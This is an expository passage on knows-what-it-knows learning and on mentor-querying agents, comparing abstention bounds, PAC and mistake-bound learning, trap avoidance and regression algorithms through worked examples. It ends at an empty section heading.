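# Knows-what-it-knows learning and agents that ask a mentor

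## Learners that predict, act and ask

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is a framework in machine learning theory. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced it for programs that must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", which they may do only a limited number of times. In 2020, researchers designed idealised agents with unlimited computing power that hand a decision to a mentor (a trusted human or policy) when they are uncertain. Both lines of work address how to avoid serious errors without asking for help forever, but they make very different assumptions and give very different guarantees about the number of questions.

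A bank might use a program that checks card payments one at a time and answers "fraud", "legitimate" or "I don't know". When the program abstains, an analyst checks the payment and decides. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, name fraud detection and medical diagnosis as natural uses for abstention, because wrong labels can do serious harm and a human can take a closer look. A confident wrong answer lets a thief through or blocks an honest customer, and nobody checks it, while an unnecessary question takes a few minutes of the analyst's time.

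Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and a question a penalty of 0.1. If the program is 80% sure of its label, the expected penalty for answering is 0.2, so it should ask. At 95% the expected penalty drops to 0.05, so it should answer. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, considers penalties of this kind, with 1 for a mistake and something less for an abstention. But the calculation works only if somebody can assign a penalty to the error and the program's 80% confidence is reliable. With a surgical robot, it isn't obvious that either condition holds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), instead requires the learner both to perform well and to ask rarely, and success at one does not make up for failure at the other. The second requirement rules out a program that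 avoids errors by sending every payment to the analyst, which would make it useless.

### Predicting one case at a time

Learning theorists call the bank's situation online prediction. In each round of the standard version, which *On Computable Online Learning* (2023) traces to work by Littlestone in 1988, an adversary presents an input, the learner predicts the output, and the adversary reveals the true one. The word "adversary" means that the learner's guarantee has to hold for the worst possible sequence of inputs, without assuming that they come from a probability distribution. The adversary need not be a real opponent, though for the bank it partly is.

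This is a harder test than the other classic setting, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. In PAC learning, as Li and colleagues describe it, inputs come from a fixed distribution, and the learner studies a batch of labelled examples before its mistakes count. When an adversary chooses the inputs, no one can predict when the last mistake will come, because the input that causes it may appear in round ten or round ten million, but theorists can limit the total number of mistakes. A mistake bound is the largest number of wrong predictions that a learner can make, over any sequence the rules allow, when it must always answer.

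The learner starts with a hypothesis class, a set of functions from inputs to outputs among which it looks for the true one. The class must exclude some functions, because if every function were possible, past examples would carry no information about new ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner does not know which patrons these are and wants to predict, from the list of people in the bar, whether there will be a fight.

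With three patrons, Ann, Bo and Cy, there are six hypotheses, one for each way of choosing an instigator and a peacemaker. Suppose Ann and Bo come in one evening and a fight breaks out. Then one of them is the instigator, and the peacemaker must be absent, so Cy is the peacemaker. The two remaining hypotheses form the version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with everything observed so far. If Ann and Cy come the next evening, both hypotheses predict peace, so the owner can be certain of it without knowing who starts the fights. If Ann comes alone, the two hypotheses give different predictions, so the owner does not know whether there will be a fight.

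All of this reasoning depends on realizability, the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the truth. Without the true hypothesis in the class, agreement among the others is not evidence of knowledge. Zhang and Chaudhuri formally define a sequence of inputs and outputs as realizable if some hypothesis in the class makes no errors on it. Suppose that the bar has no peacemaker and that Ann starts fights only on Fridays. On Thursday Ann and Bo come in and nothing happens. On Friday they come in again. Every surviving hypothesis implies peace, because each fits Thursday's outcome and none mentions the day of the week. The owner therefore predicts peace with complete confidence, but a fight breaks out.

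### Weighing hypotheses by Bayes' rule

The bar is deterministic, so one observation can rule out a hypothesis permanently. Most data are noisy, so a Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a weight and updates the weights as data come in. The weight before any data is called the prior, and the weight afterwards is called the posterior. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability it assigned to the observed data, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1.

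Suppose the bank starts to handle payments to a new merchant and considers three hypotheses, that 10%, 50% or 90% of them are fraudulent, with prior weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first payment is fraudulent. Multiplying each prior weight by the probability of fraud under its hypothesis gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives the posterior. If the second payment is also fraudulent, the bank repeats the calculation with this posterior as the new prior.

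| Share of fraud | Prior weight | After one fraud | After two frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The learner predicts by taking a weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions. Its probability that the next payment is fraud rises from 0.30 to 0.54 to 0.69. Every hypothesis still has some weight, but the one that started with the most now has very little.

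The Bayesian version of realizability requires the true hypothesis to have a positive prior weight. Updating multiplies weights, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the true hypothesis is missing, the weight concentrates on whichever other hypothesis fits the data least badly. The size of the prior weight also matters, because a true hypothesis that starts at one in a million needs far more evidence to get the most weight than one that starts at one half.

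### When the learner acts

So far the learner's answers have had no effect on which input comes next, but an agent's actions can affect what it observes. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent chooses actions, an environment responds with observations, and a reward function scores how well things are going. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

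If a task never ends, the sum of its rewards can be infinite, so theorists discount later rewards. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where γ is between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also multiply the total by 1 − γ, which keeps it between 0 and 1 when every reward is in that range. γ determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With γ = 0.99, rewards 459 or more steps ahead together carry no more than 1% of the total weight.

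The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, the rewards, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, whatever happened earlier. A board game mostly fits this model, but treating a patient whose reaction to a drug depends on something that happened years ago fits only if the state includes that event.

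An agent's choices determine what data it sees, so much of the theory built for fixed distributions no longer applies. Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal along one of three paths and learns the cost of each edge it crosses. It tries the middle path first, at a cost of 13. A standard regression on those data gives a plausible estimate of 14 for each of the other two, so the agent keeps taking the middle path. The top path actually costs 12, but the agent never finds out because it would have to leave the middle path to correct its estimate. A passive predictor with the same wrong belief would eventually see a case that exposed the error.

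### Universal AI

Universal AI is the theory of an agent that makes as few assumptions about its environment as possible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. Its central agent, AIXI, is a Bayesian whose hypotheses are world-models. Each world-model describes how observations and rewards follow from the entire history of actions and observations, with no Markov assumption. For example, one environment in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) rewards the agent only when it correctly calls the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite". The class of world-models is infinite but countable, so its members could be written in a list. AIXI's list covers every computable environment and gives more prior weight to the simpler ones.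 Kim and Lee define AIXI as the policy that is optimal in the weighted mixture of all the world-models. No computer can run AIXI, because the mixture is incomputable, and theorems in this field are about what an agent could achieve if computation were no constraint.

### Traps, and the case for a mentor

An agent could correct a wrong belief by occasionally trying every action, and much of reinforcement learning does roughly that. This works as long as every mistake is recoverable. An unrecoverable mistake leads the agent into a trap, a situation in which it can never regain the reward it has lost. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

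Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two environments to show that no algorithm can avoid this problem. In the first, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each time, while taking action *b* even once leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. The second environment swaps *a* and *b*. Nothing the agent can observe before its first move reveals which environment it is in. If it starts with *a* with probability p, it falls into the trap on its first move with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is at least a half, so whatever algorithm the agent uses, it can expect to lose at least half of the reward it could have earned in one of the two environments.

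Theorists have mostly set aside the problem of traps. Some assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others reset the agent at the end of each episode. Still others judge the agent only from the state it has reached, so an agent in a trap scores perfectly if it does as well as is possible there. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to such standards, for sufficiently general classes of environments, end up entering every trap they encounter.

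Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a more pessimistic result for universal agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, from whatever situation they are in. To meet that guarantee, an agent must keep trying everything. Unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The result applies only to agents that meet this very demanding guarantee, so Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, under which an agent does about as well as a mentor and leaves the exploring to that mentor.

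The agent must learn about the trap before it falls in, and a mentor can provide that knowledge. Designers could write the knowledge as a formal specification, but Kosoy observes that human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive. It is easier to let a person who has the knowledge act on it. When the agent asks, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent watches what the mentor does and what follows. In Kosoy's pair of environments, one question to a mentor who avoids the trap is enough to show the agent how to avoid it.

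An agent with a mentor still needs to make assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, any algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this dilemma by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense.

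The comparison here is between KWIK and two agents from universal AI that query a mentor. The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) plans for the worst case among its most probable world-models. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) copies a demonstrator and asks for help when its models of that demonstrator disagree. The first point of comparison is what each theory assumes about the world and about whoever answers the questions. The second is the model class, which ranges from six hypotheses about a bar to every environment a computer could simulate. The third is the meaning of a bound on queries, which can be a fixed limit on the number of questions over a whole lifetime or a guarantee that the probability of asking falls towards zero.

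## What the KWIK framework demands

Li and colleagues define KWIK as an exchange between a learner and an environment, which stands for whatever supplies the questions. For the bank, the environment is its customers, thieves included. Both sides know the hypothesis class H and two small numbers, ε and δ, which set how accurate and how dependable the learner has to be. A run goes as follows:

1. The environment chooses a target function h* from H and keeps it secret.
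2. The environment chooses an input x and shows it to the learner.
3. The learner either predicts an output or abstains by answering ⊥, the symbol for "I don't know".
4. After ⊥, the learner observes the correct output h*(x) or a noisy sample of it. After a prediction, it observes nothing.
5. The environment chooses another input, and the exchange continues for as long as the environment likes.

The environment may choose the target and every input in whatever way is worst for the learner. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes an adversary that knows every earlier input, prediction and label when it picks the next input. Li and colleagues wanted a guarantee this strong because they had in mind agents whose actions affect the inputs they receive. A guarantee that covers every sequence of inputs also covers the sequences those actions produce.

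Step 4 is the main difference from ordinary online prediction, where the learner sees the true output in every round and so can learn from its wrong predictions. A KWIK learner that predicts wrongly gets no correction, so it can repeat the same error for the rest of the run. The bank's program is in this position if the analysts look only at the payments on which it abstained. Sayedi and colleagues do reveal the label in every round, but without noise this makes little difference, because a learner that predicts only when it is certain of the label learns nothing from seeing it.

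The noise in step 4 can take two forms. If the correct output is a probability, such as the chance that a coin lands heads, the learner sees the result of one toss. If the output is a quantity, such as the cost of a journey, the learner sees the true value plus a random error that averages to zero.

### Accuracy and a limit on abstentions

Balsubramani's definition requires two guarantees to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ over the entire run. Every prediction must lie within ε of the correct output, and the number of abstentions must stay below a limit polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and some measure of the complexity of H. This limit is the KWIK bound, which Li and colleagues write as B(ε, δ).

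Requiring a polynomial limit on the number of questions excludes learners that eventually stop asking, but only after far too many questions. A bar with 20 patrons has 2^20 (1,048,576) possible guest lists. An owner who asked once about each list would eventually know every answer, but one more patron would double the number of questions. A polynomial limit grows much more slowly, for example with the square of the number of patrons. Li and colleagues called such a limit the ideal in 2008, while Balsubramani makes it part of the definition.

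The bound limits the number of abstentions but not their timing. A learner with a bound of ten might abstain nine times in its first week and once more eight years later, when an unusual input finally appears. The bank therefore cannot set a date when training will be finished and the analysts will no longer be needed. However, the learner can start predicting on some inputs long before it has learned the whole target function, as the bar's owner did after a single fight.

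### How wrong a KWIK learner can be

People often describe KWIK learners as making no mistakes. That is accurate for simple yes-or-no questions without noise, but otherwise it needs some qualification.

When the outputs are probabilities, ε limits how far a prediction can be from the true probability. Suppose that half of the payments to the bank's new merchant are fraudulent and that ε is 0.1. A learner that predicts 0.45 has met the requirement whether or not the next payment is fraudulent. The bank still has to approve or block that payment, and approving it carries about a 50% chance of losing money. KWIK protects the bank from predictions based on too little data to estimate the risk, but not from the risk itself.

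δ applies to the run as a whole. With δ = 0.01, the chance that the run contains any inaccurate prediction at all is at most 1%, which is much stricter than being right 99% of the time. A learner whose predictions each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong would get through 1,000 of them without an error only about once in 23,000 runs. The allowance is there because noise can mislead any learner. A fair coin sometimes lands heads twenty times in a row, and a learner that saw only those tosses would be badly wrong about the coin. But nothing in the definition limits the damage in the unlucky runs. Li and colleagues count a run as a failure after one inaccurate prediction, and a run with a thousand of them is no more of a failure.

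The accuracy requirement also depends on realizability. Li and colleagues ask for accurate predictions only if the target is in H, but they want the limit on abstentions to hold either way. A learner with the wrong hypothesis class must therefore stop abstaining at some point and predict with no guarantee of accuracy.

The learner may also never discover that H does not contain the target. Suppose the owner of the bar predicts whenever the remaining hypotheses agree, and observes the evening's outcome only after abstaining, as the protocol prescribes. The owner then abstains only when some hypotheses predict a fight and others predict peace. Whichever happens, at least one hypothesis was right, so the version space never becomes empty, even if all the hypotheses are false. With more than two possible outputs, an observation can contradict every remaining hypothesis, and the learner then knows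 that H does not contain the target. Abstaining from then on would be sensible, but on a strict reading the limit on abstentions forbids it. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the assumption that the class contains the truth, and find that learning can become substantially slower.

### Three paths with unknown costs

The agent fitted a regression to the edges it crossed and settled on the middle of three paths, at a cost of 13. Li and colleagues use the same example to show how a KWIK learner would avoid getting stuck.

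Each edge on the map has a list of three numbers, each 0 or 1, and its cost is their weighted sum. The true weights are [1, 2, 0], so an edge with the list [1, 1, 1] costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The agent knows the map and all the lists but not the weights. Every path includes four [1, 1, 1] edges, which together cost 12, so only the other edges affect which path has the lowest cost.

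After one trip along the middle path, the agent knows that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The first weight must be 1 and the other two must add up to 2, so the weights have the form [1, a, 2 − a], but the agent's data don't determine a. A standard regression would naturally settle on a = 1, which fits the data perfectly with the smallest sum of squared weights, but the true value is a = 2.

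| Path | Edges besides the four [1, 1, 1] | True cost | Regression estimate (a = 1) | Cost for any a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 | 16 − 2a |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The regression gives 14 for both the top and the bottom path, but the agent has good grounds only for the bottom path's cost, which is 14 whatever a is. Subtracting [1, 0, 0] from [1, 1, 1] gives [0, 1, 1], so the edge with that list must cost 3 − 1 = 2, and an edge with only zeros in its list costs nothing. The top path could cost 12, 14 or something else, because [0, 0, 1] is linearly independent of the lists the agent has already seen, meaning that no combination of [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0] gives it. A KWIK learner predicts the cost of an edge if it can build the edge's list by combining earlier ones, and otherwise it answers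 ⊥.

The agent still needs a rule for acting on a ⊥. Li and colleagues have it assume provisionally that an unknown edge costs 0. The top path then has an estimated cost of 12, one less than the middle path, so the agent tries it on the second trip. It observes that [0, 0, 1] does cost 0, which gives a = 2 and determines all three weights. From then on it takes the top path, knowing that no other path has a lower cost.

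The KWIK bound follows from the same reasoning. Each ⊥ adds a list independent of all the earlier ones, and at most three lists of three numbers can be independent, so the learner abstains at most three times. With d numbers per edge, it abstains at most d times on a map of any size. On each trip the agent either takes a cheapest path or discovers the cost of a new independent list, so it takes a more expensive path at most d times. In this example it takes a more expensive path once.

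Two features of the example make the task easy. Observations have no noise, so a single one determines an edge's cost. Exploring is also low-risk, because the worst outcome is a high-cost trip. In an environment with traps, an agent that assumed the best about everything unknown would walk into them.

### PAC learning and mistake bounds

*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) sets out the formal definition of PAC learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives labelled examples drawn from a distribution it does not know. It must produce, in polynomial time, a rule that with probability at least 1 − δ misclassifies less than a share ε of the cases drawn from that distribution. It must do this for every distribution and every target in the class. The parameter δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, and ε allows for cases so rare that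 even a good sample would probably miss them.

ε has a different meaning in each framework. In KWIK it limits the error of every prediction, while in PAC learning it limits the share of cases on which the rule is wrong, however large the errors in those cases. Li and colleagues' statement that PAC learners, like KWIK learners, may not make mistakes is therefore only loosely true. A PAC rule for card payments with ε = 0.01 might approve one unusual type of fraudulent payment every time. That would be tolerable if such payments stayed rare. Once thieves discover the gap, they will send little else, and the guarantee will no longer apply because the distribution has changed.

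A mistake-bound learner's guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs, but the learner makes some of its mistakes while it is already in use. Li and colleagues note that one can turn any mistake-bound learner into a PAC learner for the same class, but the reverse is not always possible.

A KWIK learner can also be turned into a learner with a mistake bound. Suppose a KWIK learner for yes-or-no questions abstains at most B times, and we make it guess whenever it would have abstained. In the mistake-bound setting it sees the correct output after each guess, just as it would have after answering ⊥. Only the guesses can be wrong, so it makes at most B mistakes. Balsubramani uses this argument to prove that KWIK learning is at least as hard as learning with a mistake bound. It can be much harder, because for some simple classes a learner that may guess makes at most one mistake,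 while a KWIK learner has to abstain exponentially many times.

A game between the environment and the learner makes the differences easier to see. In the KWIK version, the environment picks an input, and the learner either predicts the output or answers ⊥. An accurate prediction carries no penalty, and an inaccurate one carries an infinite penalty. Answering ⊥ carries a penalty of 1 and lets the learner see the output. The environment tries to maximize the learner's total penalty, and the KWIK bound of a learner that never errs is the largest total the environment can force.

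In the mistake-bound version there is no ⊥, each wrong prediction carries a penalty of 1, and the learner sees the correct output afterwards. It can guess freely, because the penalty for a wrong guess is no greater than the penalty for a question in the KWIK game. In the PAC version, inputs come from a fixed distribution instead of an opponent, and the learner is penalized only for the share of later cases it gets wrong.

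KWIK learners are so cautious because the penalty for an error is infinite. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a question, a program that is 95% sure of its label should answer. If the penalty for an error is more than 2, the same program should ask, and if it is more than 100, even a program that is 99.9% sure should ask. As the penalty grows without limit, the confidence required for an answer approaches certainty, and no number of saved questions can justify even a small risk of error. Certainty is impossible with noisy data, so the definition needs δ.

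The KWIK framework bans mistakes, although few real errors are infinitely bad. Balsubramani calls the ban "rather extreme" and expects a few errors to be acceptable in most applications if the classifier abstains less often. Sayedi and colleagues let the designer choose how many mistakes to permit. Their model is the KWIK framework when that number is zero, and becomes ordinary mistake-bound learning when the number is high enough that the learner never has to abstain.

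### Other learners that can decline to answer

The idea of saying "I don't know" to avoid a mistake is twenty years older than KWIK. Rivest and Sloan wanted a learner to learn complicated concepts, such as who counts as a dependent for tax purposes, by starting with simpler parts. One lesson might cover "my child or my parent" and another "under 19 or in college". Later lessons use the earlier parts as inputs, so an undetected error in the first lesson would spread to all the others. Their learner therefore keeps every candidate formula that fits its examples and relies on a part only where all the candidates agree. If the candidates disagree about an example in a later lesson, the learner discards that example.

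The finished program answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". It is reliable, which Rivest and Sloan define as every "yes" or "no" being correct. For example, it can answer "I don't know" when asked whether a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter is a dependent if all the relatives between them are dead. Rivest and Sloan also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" in less than a fraction ε of cases.

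Limiting the share of cases a learner leaves unanswered is much weaker than limiting the total. With ε = 0.01, a tax office that handles a million people a year could expect up to 10,000 unanswered cases every year it used the program. A KWIK learner would have a fixed number of abstentions across all years, and it would learn from each one. The older definition is stricter about accuracy, because its definite answers are always correct, while either part of the KWIK guarantee can fail, with total probability up to δ.

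Balsubramani describes a later method of the same kind, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, which trains on a batch of labelled cases and then predicts only when every hypothesis that fits the batch agrees. Any classifier that answers a case on which this method abstains could be wrong for some distribution and some target in the class. For a finite class, the upper bound on the method's abstention rate is inversely proportional to the size of the batch. If the owner of the three-patron bar had watched 100 evenings drawn from a fixed distribution, then with 95% probability the method would abstain on no more than about 7% of later evenings. With an infinite class, the method may never predict at all. In one of Balsubramani's examples, the hypotheses are straight lines and the data lie on two arcs, and the method almost surely abstains on every new point.

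Selective sampling looks closer to KWIK because the learner decides, case by case, whether to ask for a label. *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, 2006) shows how to turn a family of standard classifiers into selective samplers. But such a learner classifies every case, including the ones it asks about, so it can be wrong even when it asks. It asks at random, with a probability that changes as it learns. Its guarantees limit the expected numbers of mistakes and requests over a finite number of rounds, but a KWIK learner is not allowed those mistakes. In 2008, Li and colleagues listed as an open problem whether selective sampling algorithms could be adapted to meet the KWIK requirements.

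Li and colleagues also compare KWIK with two other online models. In the sleeping-experts model, a forecaster combines the advice of several experts, each of whom may sit out some rounds. An expert who sits out need not learn anything from that round, whereas a KWIK learner abstains in order to learn. In the apple-tasting model, the learner sees the truth only when it gives one particular answer. For example, a bank might discover a fraud only by letting the payment through. The learner therefore can't ask for information without also making a prediction.

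Conformal prediction expresses doubt differently, by giving a set of possible labels. It guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set for a payment contains both "fraud" and "legitimate", the predictor has in effect abstained. The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, so it does not cover inputs from an adversary. Even when the assumption holds, a 95% guarantee allows one true label in twenty to fall outside its set, and it does not limit how many sets contain both labels.

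## How KWIK algorithms limit their abstentions

To prove a KWIK bound, a theorist has to show that every abstention teaches the learner something and that the amount to learn is limited. Without noise, the answer after ⊥ either adds a missing entry to the learner's records or rules out at least one hypothesis. The simplest algorithm remembers every answer. With noise, a single answer may not be enough to rule anything out, so the learner collects samples until it can make an accurate estimate. Li and colleagues catalogue algorithms for both cases, along with rules for combining them.

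### Memorization and enumeration

The memorization algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each possible input, and every entry starts as ⊥. When an input first arrives, the algorithm abstains, sees the correct output and writes it in the table. If the input comes back, the algorithm repeats the stored output. It abstains at most once per input, so its KWIK bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs.

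Memorization works for any hypothesis class if the set of inputs is finite and the observations have no noise, but it never generalizes from one input to another. A bar with ten patrons has 2^10 possible guest lists, so an owner who relied on memorization might abstain 1,024 times.

The enumeration algorithm keeps the version space, which is the set of hypotheses consistent with every output seen so far. For each new input, it computes each remaining hypothesis's prediction. If they all agree, it gives their common prediction. Otherwise it abstains, receives the correct output and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else. Two hypotheses that disagree cannot both be right, so each abstention deletes at least one. Disagreement is impossible once a single hypothesis is left, so the KWIK bound is |H| − 1, where |H| is the number of hypotheses at the start.

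With ten patrons, there are ten possible instigators and nine possible peacemakers for each. That makes 90 hypotheses and a bound of 89 abstentions, compared with 1,024 for memorization. With 20 patrons, the bound rises only to 379.

Even 89 is higher than it needs to be, because the proof assumes that each abstention deletes only one hypothesis. Suppose that k of the ten patrons are in the bar. A hypothesis predicts a fight if its instigator is among the k present and its peacemaker is among the 10 − k absent, so k × (10 − k) hypotheses predict a fight. If k is between 1 and 9, this number is between 9 and 25. After the first abstention, a quiet evening therefore deletes at least nine hypotheses, and a fight deletes at least 65. No more than 81 hypotheses remain, so the owner abstains at most 80 more times, or 81 times in total.

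### Infinite classes without noise

The enumeration bound doesn't help when the class is infinite, because deleting hypotheses one at a time would never end. On the map with three paths, the learner needed at most d abstentions because each answer deletes infinitely many sets of weights at once. The cost of one edge restricts the three unknown weights to a plane. A second, independent edge narrows them to a line, and a third independent edge narrows them to a single point.

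Li and colleagues' planar-distance algorithm uses geometry in a similar way. The learner must predict the distance between an unknown point c on a plane and whatever point the environment gives it. Suppose c is (3, 4). The environment first gives (0, 0). The learner abstains and observes a distance of 5, so c must lie on a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). The environment then gives (6, 0), and the learner abstains and observes 5 again. The two circles cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4), so c must be one of those points. If the environment now gives (3, 1), the distance could be 3 or 5, so the learner has to abstain a third time. It observes 3, which identifies c, and it can predict every distance from then on.

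Instead of (3, 1), the environment could keep choosing points on the horizontal axis, each of which is equally far from (3, 4) and (3, −4). The learner can predict that (10, 0) is about 8.06 away without knowing which candidate is c. It could go a million rounds this way before its third abstention. The bound of three abstentions holds for any sequence of points, because the learner abstains only when the answer will narrow down c. In d dimensions, the same method needs at most d + 1 abstentions.

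### Learning the bias of a coin

The simplest noisy problem is a coin with an unknown probability p of landing heads. If the learner could observe p, it would abstain once. Instead, each ⊥ shows it the result of one toss. The coin-learning algorithm abstains T times and from then on predicts the share of those T tosses that landed heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance that this share is more than ε away from p to at most 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound:

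T = (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 50 × ln 40, or about 184.4, so 185 tosses are enough. At the bank, an analyst checks the first 185 payments to a new merchant, after which the program's estimate of the share of fraud is, with 95% probability, within ten percentage points of the truth. Extra accuracy requires many more samples than extra confidence does. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number of tosses to 738, while cutting δ tenfold to 0.005 raises it only to 300.

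One toss cannot rule out any value of p except 0 or 1, so the proof counts samples instead of deleted hypotheses. It also assumes that the tosses are independent and that p never changes. If thieves discover the merchant after payment 185, p will change and the estimate will be wrong from then on.

In 2008, Li and colleagues knew of no general method for adapting a noise-free KWIK algorithm to noisy observations. They had no bound for the planar-distance problem with noise, although three abstentions are enough without noise.

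### Linear functions with noise

In linear regression the learner may never see the same input twice, so it has to combine noisy samples from different inputs. Strehl and Littman give an algorithm for this in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. All the quantities are bounded, and no input has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) above 1.

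The algorithm stores every input it has abstained on, along with the output it observed. For each new input, it computes two measures of uncertainty and abstains if either exceeds a threshold.

The first measure shows how much noise from the stored outputs would carry over into a prediction. The algorithm writes the new input as a combination of stored inputs, keeping the coefficients as small as possible, and computes the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose each input is a single number, and the algorithm has stored the input 1 a hundred times. If the next input is also 1, each stored copy gets a coefficient of 1/100, and the measure is 0.1. With only one stored copy, the coefficient and the measure would both be 1, and the prediction would contain all of that observation's noise. A low value means that the new input resembles many earlier ones, so their errors largely cancel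 out.

The second measure shows how much of the new input lies in directions that the stored data barely cover. A direction counts as covered once the squared components of the stored inputs along it add up to at least 1. Suppose each input has two numbers, and the algorithm has stored [1, 0] a hundred times. For the new input [0.8, 0.6], the first measure is only 0.08, because it includes only the covered direction. But the data contain no information about the second weight. The second measure is 0.6, which is far above any reasonable threshold, so the algorithm abstains.

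If both measures are low, the algorithm predicts with the least-squares fit to the stored data. Strehl and Littman prove the algorithm's bound in three steps. They first count the rounds in which either measure can exceed its threshold. The number of these rounds is limited because each one adds a sample in a direction that had little data. With thresholds α₁ and α₂, it is on the order of d/α₁² + d/α₂², ignoring logarithmic factors.

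The second step sets the thresholds α₁ to roughly ε²/d and α₂ to ε/4. The first term is then the larger one, which gives a KWIK bound of Õ(d³/ε⁴), where Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

The third step shows that the predictions are accurate. Suppose the fitted weights gave a prediction more than ε from the correct value. Since both measures are low for this input, the fitted weights and the true weights would also have to give substantially different predictions for the stored inputs. Weights that far off would almost certainly fit the stored outputs worse than the true weights do. But the fitted weights are the ones that best fit the stored outputs, so an error this large is very unlikely.

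Noise makes the problem much harder. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the noise-free learner abstains at most ten times, while the d³/ε⁴ term in the noisy learner's bound is ten million.

### Why it matters who chooses the inputs

*Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona, 2009) solves a version of the same problem with Õ(d/ε²) questions. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that expression is 1,000 instead of ten million. The paper's noise model is also linear, but it assumes that the environment fixes the whole sequence of inputs in advance, whereas Strehl and Littman let the environment choose each input after seeing all the earlier inputs and outputs.

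Coins show why it matters whether the environment chooses its inputs before or after seeing the noise. If someone picks a fair coin and then tosses it ten times, the chance of ten heads is about one in a thousand. But if they toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each and then look for one that always landed heads, they have about a 62% chance of finding it. In regression, the noise in the stored outputs distorts the estimate more in some directions than in others. A standard inequality is enough to limit the error of each prediction separately when the inputs are fixed in advance, but an environment that has seen the noise can choose the input on which the estimate is worst.

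Strehl and Littman's proof therefore has to cover every set of weights the regression might produce. They lay a fine grid over the possible weights and keep the chance of failure, summed over all grid points, below δ. This requires more samples, but it is necessary when an agent's actions affect its inputs.

Unlike Strehl and Littman's bound, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' limit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so strictly speaking it is not a KWIK bound. The growth is slow, since going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that any algorithm needs at least on the order of d/ε² questions, even when the inputs are fixed in advance. Strehl and Littman's bound exceeds this minimum by a factor of about d²/ε², which is 10,000 in the example.

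A coin learner can ask all its questions at the start because there is only one input to learn about. A linear learner has to decide, as each input arrives, whether to ask about it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that if it instead asked about the first 1,000 inputs and then stopped, an adversary would fill that phase with uninformative inputs.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested their algorithm on 10,000 random points on a circle. The largest error stayed below ε, and the number of questions was roughly proportional to 1/ε², as the theory predicts. But the errors were much smaller than ε and hardly depended on it, so the algorithm asked more often than accuracy required. For their remaining tests, they used a looser rule that led to fewer questions.

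### Combining learners for separate parts of a problem

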